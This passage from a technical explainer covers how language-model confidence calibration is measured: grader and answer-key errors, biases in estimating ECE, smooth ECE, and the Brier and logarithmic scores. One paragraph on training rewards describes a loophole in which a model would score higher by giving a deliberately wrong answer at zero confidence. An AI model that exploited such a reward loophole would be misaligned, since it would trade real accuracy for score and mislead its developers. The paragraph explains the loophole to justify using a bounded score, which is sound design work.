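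Audits in other fields have found better agreement between model graders and people. In data analysis, *LongDS-Bench* (2026) had annotators regrade 450 answers without seeing the model grader's verdicts. They judged 22 of the 225 accepted answers wrong and 9 of the 225 rejected answers right. In neuroimaging, *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) reports that a human confirmed 261 of 272 model verdicts. The other 11 were off by one step on a severity scale, and the model graders tended to be too strict.

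A grader's average error rate does not show whether its errors are concentrated on hard questions, which matters for calibration. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader that, without official answers, rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Such a grader would make a calibrated model look overconfident on hard questions only, which is half of the hard-easy effect (overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones).

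### A study that changed after regrading

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) shows how grader error can affect published conclusions. The study tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Mistral, Gemma 2 and two versions of Llama 3). Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, for a total of 224,000 trials. The study used length-normalized token probability as the measure of confidence.

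The original scorer accepted an answer if it matched a listed alias exactly or had at least 85% string similarity to one. Cacioli later compared the scorer with 1,200 human judgements and found it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. It missed correct names inside longer sentences, and some models wrote much longer answers than others. At those rates, two perfectly calibrated models answering at 0.9 confidence would be scored as 0.42 and 0.67 accurate, and the one with longer answers would look far more overconfident.

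The corrected scorer also accepts an answer that contains a complete alias. This raised agreement with the human labels from 0.76 to 0.86, but its false-positive rate was 1.4%. Measured accuracy on the trivia questions rose by 13.3 points for Mistral, from 42.7% to 56.0%, but by only 2.7 to 5.0 points for the other three models.

The correction most affected the claim that the less accurate a model was, the better its confidence predicted which answers were right. Earlier versions of the paper had reported a perfect inverse ranking (a rank correlation of −1.00) on the trivia questions. After the correction, this weakened to −0.80, and there was no correlation on a second set of questions. Mistral fell from first to third of the four models in how informative its confidence was. Cacioli withdrew the claim and attributed most of the original pattern to the scorer.

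Other findings held up. Gemma's confidence was still the least informative on the trivia questions, although Mistral's was now the least informative on the second set. Raising the temperature still lowered accuracy while barely changing how informative confidence was for three of the four models. Science and technology, previously the weakest domain for three models, was now the weakest for all four. Models with more informative confidence gained more accuracy from answering only the half of the questions they were most confident about. The rank correlation between the two rose from 0.80 to 1.00, but with only four models, a perfect match has a 1 in 24 chance of arising at random.

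The new labels also contain errors. In a further check of 630 responses from seven models, 18.4% of the answers that the corrected scorer still rejected were right, and that share differed between models by a factor of 2.4.

### Wrong answer keys

Even a grader that applies its rule perfectly can misgrade a response when the official answer is wrong. If 15% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 85%. A calibrated model at 0.99 confidence would have a measured accuracy of about 0.84, ignoring the occasional mistake that matches a wrong official answer. The gap between confidence and measured accuracy is largest at high confidence, so wrong official answers penalise the best models most.

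The answers in *Humanity's Last Exam* have been examined the most closely. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the research organisation FutureHouse found about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers incorrect or misleading. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answers fully. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count an answer as wrong, so part of the dispute is over what counts as an error.

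*HLE-Verified* reviewed all 2,500 questions. Its reviewers accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Some of the revised questions had faults only in the wording or the worked solution, not in the answer key. On text questions where the reviewers changed the problem or the answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28. Human experts made the final decisions, but models helped to find the faults and propose repairs, which may have biased the new keys towards answers that models give.

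The kind of fault also varied by subject. Among the questions that failed the first review, 37% of the mathematics answers and 38% of those in biology and medicine were definitely wrong. In physics and engineering, the reviewers couldn't determine whether most of the answers were right. Correcting the key can fix wrong answers, but accuracy can't be measured meaningfully on a question without a settled answer, whatever the model's confidence.

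*HLE-Verified* cites a public collection of claimed errors in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but the collection doesn't establish an error rate. A quick way to look for wrong answer keys is to recheck the questions that almost every model gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) did this for the multiple-choice questions on three statistics exams and found two wrong keys, both among the 25 multiple-choice questions on a high-school exam. This method misses a wrong key whenever several models make the same mistake as the person who wrote it.

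## Expected calibration error and its estimates

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common way to reduce a reliability diagram to one number. An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, measures the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, n is the total number of answers, and the sum runs over the bins. The vertical bars remove the sign of the gap, so overconfidence and underconfidence count equally.

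The model that answered 100 questions in the first section used only three levels of confidence, so each level can be a bin.

| Confidence | Share of answers | Gap | Share × gap | Share × gap² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.00075 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.01125 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 0.090 | 0.01200 |

The ECE is 0.09. It equals the model's overconfidence only because the model isn't underconfident at any confidence level. The earlier model, which was 70% accurate at confidences of both 0.9 and 0.5, has an overconfidence of zero because its errors cancel, but its ECE is 0.2.

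### Average, root-mean-square and maximum error

The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging them, then takes the square root. In the example it is √0.012 = 0.110. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.15.

Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps more weight. Suppose one model is overconfident by 0.1 on every answer, while another is overconfident by 0.5 on a fifth of its answers and perfectly calibrated on the rest. Both have an ECE of 0.10, but their RMS errors are 0.10 and 0.22. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain et al., 2022) uses the RMS version because very badly calibrated predictions tend to do the most harm.

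The maximum error doesn't depend on how many answers are in the worst bin. One wrong answer at 0.9 confidence, alone in its bin, produces a maximum error of 0.9 even if the other 999 answers are perfectly calibrated. The worst bin may also be irrelevant to a user who accepts only the most confident answers and so needs the error at the highest confidence level. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) measured confidence on a five-level scale while models filled gaps in proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 had a maximum error of 0.22, but its error at the highest level was only 0.05.

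Values of ECE, RMS error and maximum error aren't comparable with one another. Gopalan and Hu (2025) note in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that the error rises with the power used in the average, so on the same bins the RMS error is never below the ECE, and the maximum is never below either. A value of 0.09 in one paper and 0.15 in another could therefore describe the same answers if the papers use different measures. The names of the measures can also mislead. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) list an ECE of 0.317 and an RMS error of 0.071 for the same model and test. The RMS error can't be below the ECE on the same bins, so the two columns must measure different things.

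### How the bins affect the score

Few answers have exactly the same token probability. If every answer had its own bin, the accuracy in each bin would be 0 or 1. A perfectly calibrated model answering with 0.8 confidence would then have an ECE of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Evaluators therefore have to pool answers with similar confidence.

Pooling answers in a bin can also hide errors. Suppose half the answers have a confidence of 0.82 and an accuracy of 0.92, and the other half have a confidence of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.78. In a bin from 0.8 to 0.9, the mean confidence and the accuracy are both 0.85, so the gap is zero. Splitting the bin at 0.85 would reveal an error of 0.10 in each half.

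*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that, with unlimited data, a binned estimate is never higher than the true calibration error. The paper also estimates an image classifier's calibration error with increasing numbers of bins. The estimate was about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

According to Roelofs and colleagues, the most popular choice is 15 bins of equal width. ffrench-Constant uses ten and warns that the results are sensitive to the number of bins. Language models are often very confident, so most of their answers land in the top one or two equal-width bins, and the other bins hold too few to measure accuracy well. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026), which tests models that process audio, avoids this with equal-mass bins. It sorts the answers by confidence and divides them into groups of about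 the same size. Some researchers call the error computed with these bins adaptive calibration error.

Equal-mass bins work badly when many answers have the same confidence, as can happen in practice. If 100 answers have a confidence of 0.8 and 80 are right, their ECE in a single bin is 0. Split into ten bins of ten, the same answers have an ECE of about 0.09 if they are in random order and 0.32 if the file lists all the correct ones first. In Dai and Wang's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a confidence of 100 on 68.4% of questions, so at least six of ten equal-mass bins would contain only that value.

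Round confidence values cause a different problem for equal-width bins, because they often fall on a bin boundary. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) puts a boundary value in the lower bin, while *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) puts it in the upper bin. Suppose a model gives half its answers with confidence 0.90 and is right on 96% of them, and gives the other half with confidence 1.00 and is right on 90%. With ten bins, the first rule separates the two groups and the ECE is 0.08. The second rule puts them in the same bin, with a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.93, and the ECE is 0.02.

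*Rescaling confidence* (2026) found a milder version of this with GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. The model's reported confidences clustered at values such as 90, 95 and 100, and its ECE differed by up to about 13% between calculations with 10 and 20 bins.

When a model uses only a few confidence values, the simplest solution is to give each value its own bin, as in the 100-answer example. This removes the arbitrary boundaries and keeps tied answers together, though the measured accuracy for rarely used values will still be noisy. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) recommends this approach for forecasts in multiples of 10%, even though it proposes a method without bins.

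### Why small samples make a model look worse

In a finite sample, even a perfectly calibrated model will be slightly above the diagonal in some bins and slightly below it in others. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so these chance errors add up instead of cancelling.

The size of the effect is easy to estimate. If a bin holds n_b independent answers from a calibrated model at confidence p, the standard deviation of its accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n_b). For a normal distribution, the average distance from the mean is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. This gives

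expected gap ≈ √(2/π) × √(p(1 − p)/n_b).

With p = 0.8 and 50 answers in the bin, the expected gap is about 0.045. If every bin has the same expected gap, the average ECE is also 0.045. The table shows the average ECE of a perfectly calibrated model with ten equally full bins, all at a confidence of about 0.8.

| Answers in total | Answers per bin | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
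| 500 | 50 | 0.045 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 0.014 |

The first row could describe a 30-question mathematics exam with three questions in each of ten bins. For a calibrated model, the approximation gives an expected ECE of 0.18. At a confidence of 0.8, the model gets three, two, one or none of the three answers in a bin right with probabilities of 0.512, 0.384, 0.096 and 0.008. The gaps between accuracy and confidence are then 0.20, 0.13, 0.47 and 0.80, and their probability-weighted average, 0.205, is the exact value. If the bins instead have confidences of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, the average is 0.19. An ECE of 0.20 on such an exam is therefore no evidence of miscalibration.

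In the 100-answer example, a calibrated model with the same confidences would have an average measured ECE of about 0.05. Subtracting this from the measured 0.09 would be wrong because the bias depends on the size of the true gaps, and is greatest when there is no true gap. If a bin's true gap is 0.15, chance increases the measured gap about as often as it decreases it, so the errors mostly cancel.

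*The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured how ECE estimates for a badly calibrated model vary with sample size. It drew 100 random subsets of each size from 771 sentences that test for gender bias. The mean ECE fell only from 0.263 with 50 sentences to 0.240 with 500, but the standard deviation between subsets fell from 0.038 to 0.008. The standard deviation of 0.008 is somewhat too small, because subsets of 500 drawn from 771 sentences overlap heavily.

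Small differences in ECE between methods can easily result from the number of bins or from chance. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), verbalized confidence on 842 questions had an ECE of 0.037 with 15 bins, compared with 0.050 for a probe of the model's internal activations. With ten bins, the scores were 0.033 and 0.034, so the gap shrank from 0.013 to 0.001. The model answered 28% of these questions correctly. At that accuracy, chance alone could give a perfectly calibrated method an ECE of up to about 0.05 with 15 bins and 0.04 with ten.

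Roelofs and colleagues simulated how many answers it takes to tell a miscalibrated model from a calibrated one, with a 5% false alarm rate. With fewer than 500 answers, they could reliably detect only calibration errors above 0.10. Detecting an error of 0.02 took more than 10,000 answers. Many benchmarks have far fewer questions. *ConfidenceBench* has 200, and with 20 answers per bin, a calibrated model with confidence around 0.8 would still have an average ECE of 0.07.

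### Correcting the bias

To find out which estimators are least biased, we need cases where the true calibration error is known. Roelofs and colleagues create such cases with a method they call "bias by construction":

1. Choose a distribution of confidences and a curve that gives the true accuracy at each confidence. They fitted both to the outputs of ten real image classifiers.
2. Calculate the true calibration error from the distribution and the curve.
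3. Draw a sample of simulated answers and estimate the error from it, as if the truth were unknown.
4. Repeat this many times. The average estimate minus the true error is the bias.

Equal-mass bins gave less biased estimates than equal-width bins in all of these tests. The best number of bins grew with the sample size, because more answers allow finer bins without too much noise.

The paper also proposes a way to choose the number of bins automatically, called the monotonic sweep. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds more as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. It then calculates the error using the last set of bins that met this condition. On realistic data, its average bias was about 31% smaller than that of the debiased estimator described below. When the researchers used calibration error to choose between three recalibration methods for each of ten classifiers,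 the sweep picked the best method for seven classifiers, while the standard ECE did so for three.

*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the sweep for all its measurements on language models. The sweep assumes that accuracy rises with confidence, and its result can be misleading when that assumption fails, as it does for the model that is right 70% of the time at both 0.9 and 0.5. In about half of all samples from that model, the more confident answers will happen to be slightly less accurate, so the sweep falls back to a single bin and gives an error near 0. In the other half, it gives an error closer to the true value of 0.2.

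The debiased estimator, which comes from meteorology, estimates how much noise adds to each squared gap and subtracts it. Kumar and colleagues write the squared error as

Σ (n_b / n) × [(confidence_b − accuracy_b)² − accuracy_b(1 − accuracy_b) / (n_b − 1)].

In the 100-answer example, the correction is 0.0130 for the bin at 0.55, 0.0072 for the bin at 0.75 and 0.0033 for the bin at 0.95. The correction lowers the sum from 0.0120 to 0.0056 and the RMS error from 0.110 to 0.075. The corrected value is negative in the two lower bins because their gaps are smaller than chance would typically produce. For a well-calibrated model, the whole sum can be negative. It then has no real square root, and the evaluator can only report finding no error.

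Kumar and colleagues prove that, with the ordinary estimator, the number of answers needed for a good estimate grows in proportion to the number of bins, but with the debiased estimator it grows only in proportion to the square root of the number of bins. In their experiments, the debiased estimator's advantage was clear with 100 bins and less clear with ten.

No such simple formula exists for ordinary ECE, so Kumar and colleagues estimate its bias by simulation. They draw new accuracies around the measured ones, recalculate the ECE each time, and subtract the average increase from the original ECE. This lowers the example's ECE from 0.09 to about 0.064. They call the method a heuristic and offer no guarantee for it. Neither correction can recover errors that cancel inside a bin.

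Roelofs and colleagues found that the debiased estimator was less biased than the sweep estimator when the model was perfectly calibrated, and that the sweep estimator was less biased when it wasn't. The best choice therefore depends partly on the model's calibration, which is what the evaluator is trying to measure. Both estimators did better than standard ECE.

### Smooth ECE and the distance from calibration

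ECE can change sharply when a model's confidence barely changes, and more data doesn't fix this. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two equally common questions, one of which the model always gets wrong and the other always right. If its confidence is 0.5 on both, it is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is 0. If its confidence is 0.499 on the question it gets wrong and 0.501 on the other, each confidence value has an accuracy of 0 or 1 and the ECE jumps to 0.499. Binning doesn't reliably fix this, because the result depends on the number of bins. With an odd number of equal-width bins, both values fall in the middle bin and the ECE is 0, but with an even number, a boundary separates them and the ECE is 0.499.

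Błasiok and colleagues propose instead measuring the distance from calibration, which is the smallest average change in confidence that would make the model perfectly calibrated. In the two-question example it is 0.001, since moving both confidences to 0.5 is enough.

In the 100-answer example, the distance is 0.09, the same as the ECE. Replacing each confidence with the accuracy at that level calibrates the model and changes the confidences by an average of 0.09. No smaller average change would work, because mean confidence has to fall from 0.81 to 0.72.

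In most cases the distance is hard to calculate. It also depends on which questions received which confidence, so confidences and outcomes alone can't determine it exactly. Smooth ECE is a practical substitute. It replaces the bins with a bell-shaped weight K that is largest for answers with a confidence near t and falls off over a width σ:

smooth ECE at width σ = ∫ |(1/n) Σ K(t, s_i)(C_i − s_i)| dt

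Here s_i is the confidence of answer i, and C_i is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. At each point t on the confidence scale, the formula averages the errors of nearby answers, so errors in opposite directions cancel only if the confidences are close together. It then adds up the absolute values of these averages over the scale.

Widening the curve never raises the score, so exactly one width equals the score it produces. Błasiok and Nakkiran use that width, so the evaluator does not have to choose one. For the confidences of 0.499 and 0.501, this width is about 0.02, so smooth ECE is also about 0.02 rather than 0.499.

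Smooth ECE is provably at least half the distance from calibration and at most twice the square root of that distance, using a version of the distance that needs only confidences and outcomes. These limits are wide. At a distance of 0.01, smooth ECE could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.20.

A drawback of the automatic width is that it differs from model to model. Nakkiran and colleagues fixed it at 0.05 for their language models to make the results easier to compare with ordinary ECE, and accepted slightly weaker guarantees. Smooth ECE still takes absolute values, so small samples push it upwards. Smoothing also doesn't always reduce bias. Roelofs and colleagues tested an earlier smoothing method and found that it had the least bias for perfectly calibrated models but by far the most on realistic data.

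Błasiok and colleagues suggest that evaluators who prefer bins can shift all the boundaries by the same random amount and add the average bin width to the resulting ECE. This sum is an upper bound on the distance from calibration, but with ten bins the added width is 0.1, which is more than the ECE in the 100-answer example.

### What better estimation can't fix

If the model in the 100-answer example gave every answer a confidence of 0.72, its ECE would fall from 0.09 to 0. Changing the bins or the estimator would not fix this, because a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy is calibrated, even though it doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. If the model's true accuracy is 72%, the same constant confidence would also give a low ECE on another 100 questions, about 0.04 on average, all of it due to chance.

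Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, compare several ways of assigning confidence to a model that is right half the time.

| Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The confidences in the last row have the worst ECE, but a user who accepts only answers with confidence above 0.5 would make no mistakes with them. A constant confidence of 0.5 doesn't help the user decide which answers to accept, yet its ECE and smooth ECE are both 0.

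This also happened in a small 2026 benchmark that asked six models to estimate the number of species in various bird genera, families and orders. GPT-4o had the lowest ECE, although newer models made more accurate estimates. Its confidence hardly varied and happened to match its accuracy, which also hardly varied.

Confidence can vary and still have a low ECE if it stays close to the model's overall accuracy, as verbalized confidence did in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics*. After adjustment, verbalized confidence never went above 0.50 in nine of ten test conditions. Answer consistency had a higher calibration error but was about twice as good at separating questions by how likely the model was to be right.

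ECE does not measure discrimination, so *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measures it separately. ECE is also not a proper scoring rule, so a model can sometimes improve its score by reporting something other than its best estimate.

### Reasons to keep using ECE

Some of ECE's problems are less serious in practice than in theory. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram et al., 2024) compared binned ECE with a smoothed version on image classifiers and found that the two stayed close. Large differences between language models can also remain when the estimator changes. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang et al., 2026) introduced a way to adjust a model's confidence without labelled answers, which lowered the ten-bin ECE of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.25 to 0.13 on one set of exam questions. The adjusted models still consistently did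 better than the unadjusted ones when measured with other kinds of bins and with smooth ECE.

ECE is easy to understand. An ECE of 0.09 means confidence differs from accuracy by nine percentage points on average. Błasiok and Nakkiran think it has stayed popular partly because readers can see it on a reliability diagram, as the average vertical distance from the diagonal. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models* acknowledges that ECE depends on the bins and can be misleadingly low for very accurate models, but reports it because it is easy to interpret and earlier papers used it.

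A low calibration error is also useful for decisions. Gopalan and Hu describe someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by getting caught in the rain without one. Someone who knew the true chance of rain should carry an umbrella whenever that chance was at least 10%. If the forecast is calibrated, the same rule is also best for someone who knows only the forecast.

An ECE is much easier to interpret when reported with the number of answers, the type and number of bins, and the score that a perfectly calibrated model would get. To estimate that score without rerunning the model, an evaluator can keep the model's confidences, randomly mark each answer right with a probability equal to its confidence, recalculate the ECE, and average the results over many repetitions. For the 100-answer example, this gives about 0.05, compared with the measured 0.09.

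## Proper scoring rules: the Brier and logarithmic scores

A scoring rule gives each answer a penalty based on its confidence s and its outcome C, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Let q be the true chance that the answer is correct. The rule is proper if stating s = q always minimizes the expected penalty, and strictly proper if every other s gives a higher expected penalty.

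Many natural penalties fail this test. Under the absolute error |s − C|, a model with a 70% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 if it states 0.7, but only 0.30 if it states 1. Absolute error therefore rewards overconfidence. Even without deliberate misreporting, this can lead to overconfident models, because developers choose prompts, recalibration methods and training rewards by the scores they produce.

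### Two proofs

The Brier score is the average of (s − C)². By the identity already derived for response calibration, its expected value for one answer is

(s − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) doesn't depend on s, and (s − q)² is zero only at s = q, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

The logarithmic score is −ln s for a correct answer and −ln(1 − s) for a wrong one. Its expected value is −q ln s − (1 − q) ln(1 − s), and the slope of this expression is

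(s − q) / (s(1 − s)).

The slope is negative when s is below q and positive when s is above it, so the minimum is again at s = q.

Papers use several versions of the Brier score for multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.10, 0.10, 0.75 and 0.05 to the four options of the isotope question, and the third is correct. Scoring only the chosen answer gives 0.25² = 0.0625. Brier's original version sums the squared errors over all the options, which gives 0.085. Some authors then divide this sum by the number of options, which gives 0.021.

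### How the scores treat a confident error

| Confidence in a wrong answer | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

One wrong answer at confidence 1 makes the average logarithmic score infinite. This happens in practice with verbalized confidence. In Dai and Wang's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 100% on 14% of all questions. An evaluator could cap confidence, but the choice of cap would have a large effect on the result. Those errors would add 0.66 to the average score with a cap of 0.99, and 0.99 with a cap of 0.999. The Brier score needs no cap, and the same errors add 0.14 to its average.

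The scores also differ on smaller errors. Overstating confidence by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score whatever the true chance is. The same error adds 0.02 to the expected logarithmic score if the true chance is 0.50, but 0.17 if it is 0.89. The two scores can also rank models differently. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, discusses an event with a 10% chance of happening. A forecast of 0 has an expected Brier score of 0.1, slightly better than the 0.1125 for a forecast of 25%, though many people would consider 25% more sensible. The 25% forecast has the better expected logarithmic score, because the expected penalty for a forecast of 0 is infinite.

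Both scores add up the penalties for decisions made at different confidence thresholds. Suppose a user releases every answer with confidence of at least t, and the penalty is t for releasing a wrong answer and 1 − t for withholding a correct one. With these penalties, someone who knew each answer's true chance of being correct would also use t as the cut-off. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) builds strictly proper scores by taking a weighted sum of such penalties over all values of t. The Brier score gives every t a weight of 2. The logarithmic score uses a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at 0.5 and about 101 at 0.99, so it suits applications where people act only on near-certainty.

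The logarithmic score's infinite penalty causes trouble when the score is part of a training reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models with the reward C − (s − C)², where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, s is the stated confidence, and (s − C)² is the Brier penalty. If an answer has probability q of being right and the model states q as its confidence, the average reward is q², so the model should always give its most likely answer. With the logarithmic penalty instead, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% would receive 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 would receive 0. The deliberately wrong answer would score higher whenever the model's best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this loophole as the reason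 for using a bounded score.

### The three parts of the Brier score

The 100-answer example has a Brier score of 0.2045. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* presents a simple way to break down a Brier score by scoring the same answers with three sets of confidences.

| Confidences | Brier score |
|---|---|
| As stated: 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 | 0.2045 |
| Recalibrated to the accuracy at each level: 0.55, 0.70 and 0.80 | 0.1925 |
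| The overall accuracy, 0.72, for every answer | 0.2016 |

Reliability is the stated score minus the recalibrated score, 0.0120. Resolution is the overall-accuracy score minus the recalibrated score, 0.0091. Uncertainty is the overall-accuracy score itself, 0.2016. Therefore

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty = 0.0120 − 0.0091 + 0.2016 = 0.2045.

In terms of bins, the parts are

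reliability = Σ (n_b / n) × (confidence_b − accuracy_b)²

resolution = Σ (n_b / n) × (accuracy_b − accuracy)²

uncertainty = accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

**Reliability** is the amount added to the Brier score by using the model's stated confidences without recalibrating them. Despite the name, a lower value is better. It equals the square of the RMS calibration error, here 0.110².

**Resolution** is the benefit of having different confidences for different answers. It is zero if accuracy is the same at every level of confidence. Here it is only 4.5% of the uncertainty, so even after perfect recalibration the confidences would be little help in deciding which answers to check. The forecasting researchers Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can repair reliability but can't improve resolution, so a developer whose model has poor resolution needs a better source of confidence or a better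 model.

**Uncertainty** depends only on accuracy. It is highest, at 0.25, when the model is right half the time, and zero when it is always right or always wrong.

The logarithmic score can be decomposed in the same way. In the example it is 0.643, which is 0.072 for reliability, minus 0.022 for resolution, plus 0.593 for uncertainty. The reliability term, which measures miscalibration, is more than three times the resolution term, compared with 1.3 times for the Brier score. This difference is mostly due to the ten wrong answers given with 0.95 confidence.

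### Bins and small samples

The Brier score can be computed without bins, but splitting it into its three parts usually requires them. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) shows that this decomposition is exact for every proper scoring rule if all the answers in a bin have the same confidence. If confidences vary within a bin, the parts no longer add up to the score.

In the earlier case, half the answers have a confidence of 0.82 and an accuracy of 0.92, and the other half have a confidence of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.78. The Brier score is 0.1326. With a separate bin for each confidence value, reliability is 0.0100, resolution is 0.0049 and uncertainty is 0.1275, and reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty equals the Brier score. With a single bin from 0.8 to 0.9, reliability and resolution are both zero, so the same formula gives only 0.1275. Of the missing 0.0051, 0.0009 comes from the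 spread of confidences within the bin and 0.0042 comes from the more confident answers being correct less often.

*Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) replaces the bins with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting accuracy curve that never falls as confidence rises, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose a number of bins. The curve can still fit chance variation. In the case above, where accuracy falls as confidence rises, the curve would be flat and would hide the resolution that separate bins reveal.

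Chance inflates both reliability and resolution in small samples. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* notes that the decomposition therefore overstates how good a score recalibration could achieve. In the 100-answer example, the debiased estimator has already reduced reliability to 0.0056, and a similar correction reduces resolution from 0.0091 to about 0.005.

### The argument for proper scores over ECE

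In *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, Ferrer and Ramos (2024) argue that evaluators should compare models by proper scores rather than calibration error.

1. People use confidence to make decisions, so a measure of its quality should reflect how good those decisions are.
2. Good decisions require confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones, as well as numbers that match accuracy.
3. ECE measures only the match with accuracy, and a constant confidence can bring it to zero.
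4. A proper score is an average cost of decisions made by taking the confidences at face value, so it reflects both qualities.
5. Evaluators should therefore compare models by a proper score, and use calibration error only to find out whether a model needs recalibration.

In their view, reporting ECE next to accuracy doesn't solve the problem. If one model has lower calibration error and another has higher accuracy, the two numbers don't determine which model to use.

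Resin gives an example of how misleading a low calibration error can be. An earlier study had recommended a recalibration method for image classifiers because it gave the lowest calibration error. Resin applied it to the outputs of seven classifiers on two image sets. On the set with 100 classes, the miscalibration part of the Brier score fell by more than 90%, but the total score rose to more than two and a half times its original value and accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%. A smoothed isotonic regression improved the Brier score slightly, with almost no loss of accuracy. Recalibrating a language model's confidence in an answer it has already given can't lower accuracy, but it can still destroy resolution by giving many answers the same value.

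Premise 4 is less convincing for a user with one fixed cut-off. A company that releases only answers with a confidence of 0.95 or above doesn't care about errors at 0.55, yet the Brier score counts them. Ferrer and Ramos also seem to overstate their case when they say that reporting calibration has no practical role if nobody can change the system. A user who can't recalibrate a chatbot still benefits from knowing that the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right only 80% of the time.

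### The main objection

A proper score depends on both a model's accuracy and its calibration. Suppose one model is right on 90% of its answers and always gives a confidence of 1, while another is right on 70% and always gives 0.7. The first has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.10 compared with 0.21, although only the second is calibrated. That ranking is useful for choosing a model to answer questions, but the score doesn't show which model's confidence is reliable.

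The score also depends on how hard the questions are. Hoessly simulated medical forecasts for which the true risks were known. A model of osteoporosis that overstated every risk by 0.1 had a median Brier score of 0.064, while a perfect model of smoking had 0.168. Osteoporosis was rare in the data, so most cases were easy to predict. Difficulty can differ even when the events are equally common. In two simulations where the event happened half the time, a forecaster with random errors of up to 0.2 scored 0.179 in the first and a perfect forecaster scored 0.200 in the second, because the true risks in the second were closer to 50%.

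The problem is worse for language models, because the uncertainty part of the score can differ between two models even on the same benchmark. Each model predicts whether its own answers are correct, and the two models give different answers, whereas two weather forecasters who predict rain for the same days face the same outcomes.

One reply is to report the three parts alongside the total. Another is to use a skill score, which compares the model with a base-rate forecast that gives every answer the model's overall accuracy:

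skill = 1 − Brier score / uncertainty = (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty.

A perfect score gives a skill of 1, and a skill of 0 means the confidences are no better than the base rate. In the example,

skill = 1 − 0.2045 / 0.2016 = −0.014.

Assuming a 72% chance that each answer is correct would score slightly better than using the model's stated confidences. Recalibration would raise the Brier skill to 0.045 on the same answers. The logarithmic skill is −0.084, lower than the Brier skill because the logarithmic score penalizes confident errors more heavily. With only 100 answers, the standard error of the Brier skill is about 0.08, too large to conclude that the model's confidences are worse than the base rate in general.

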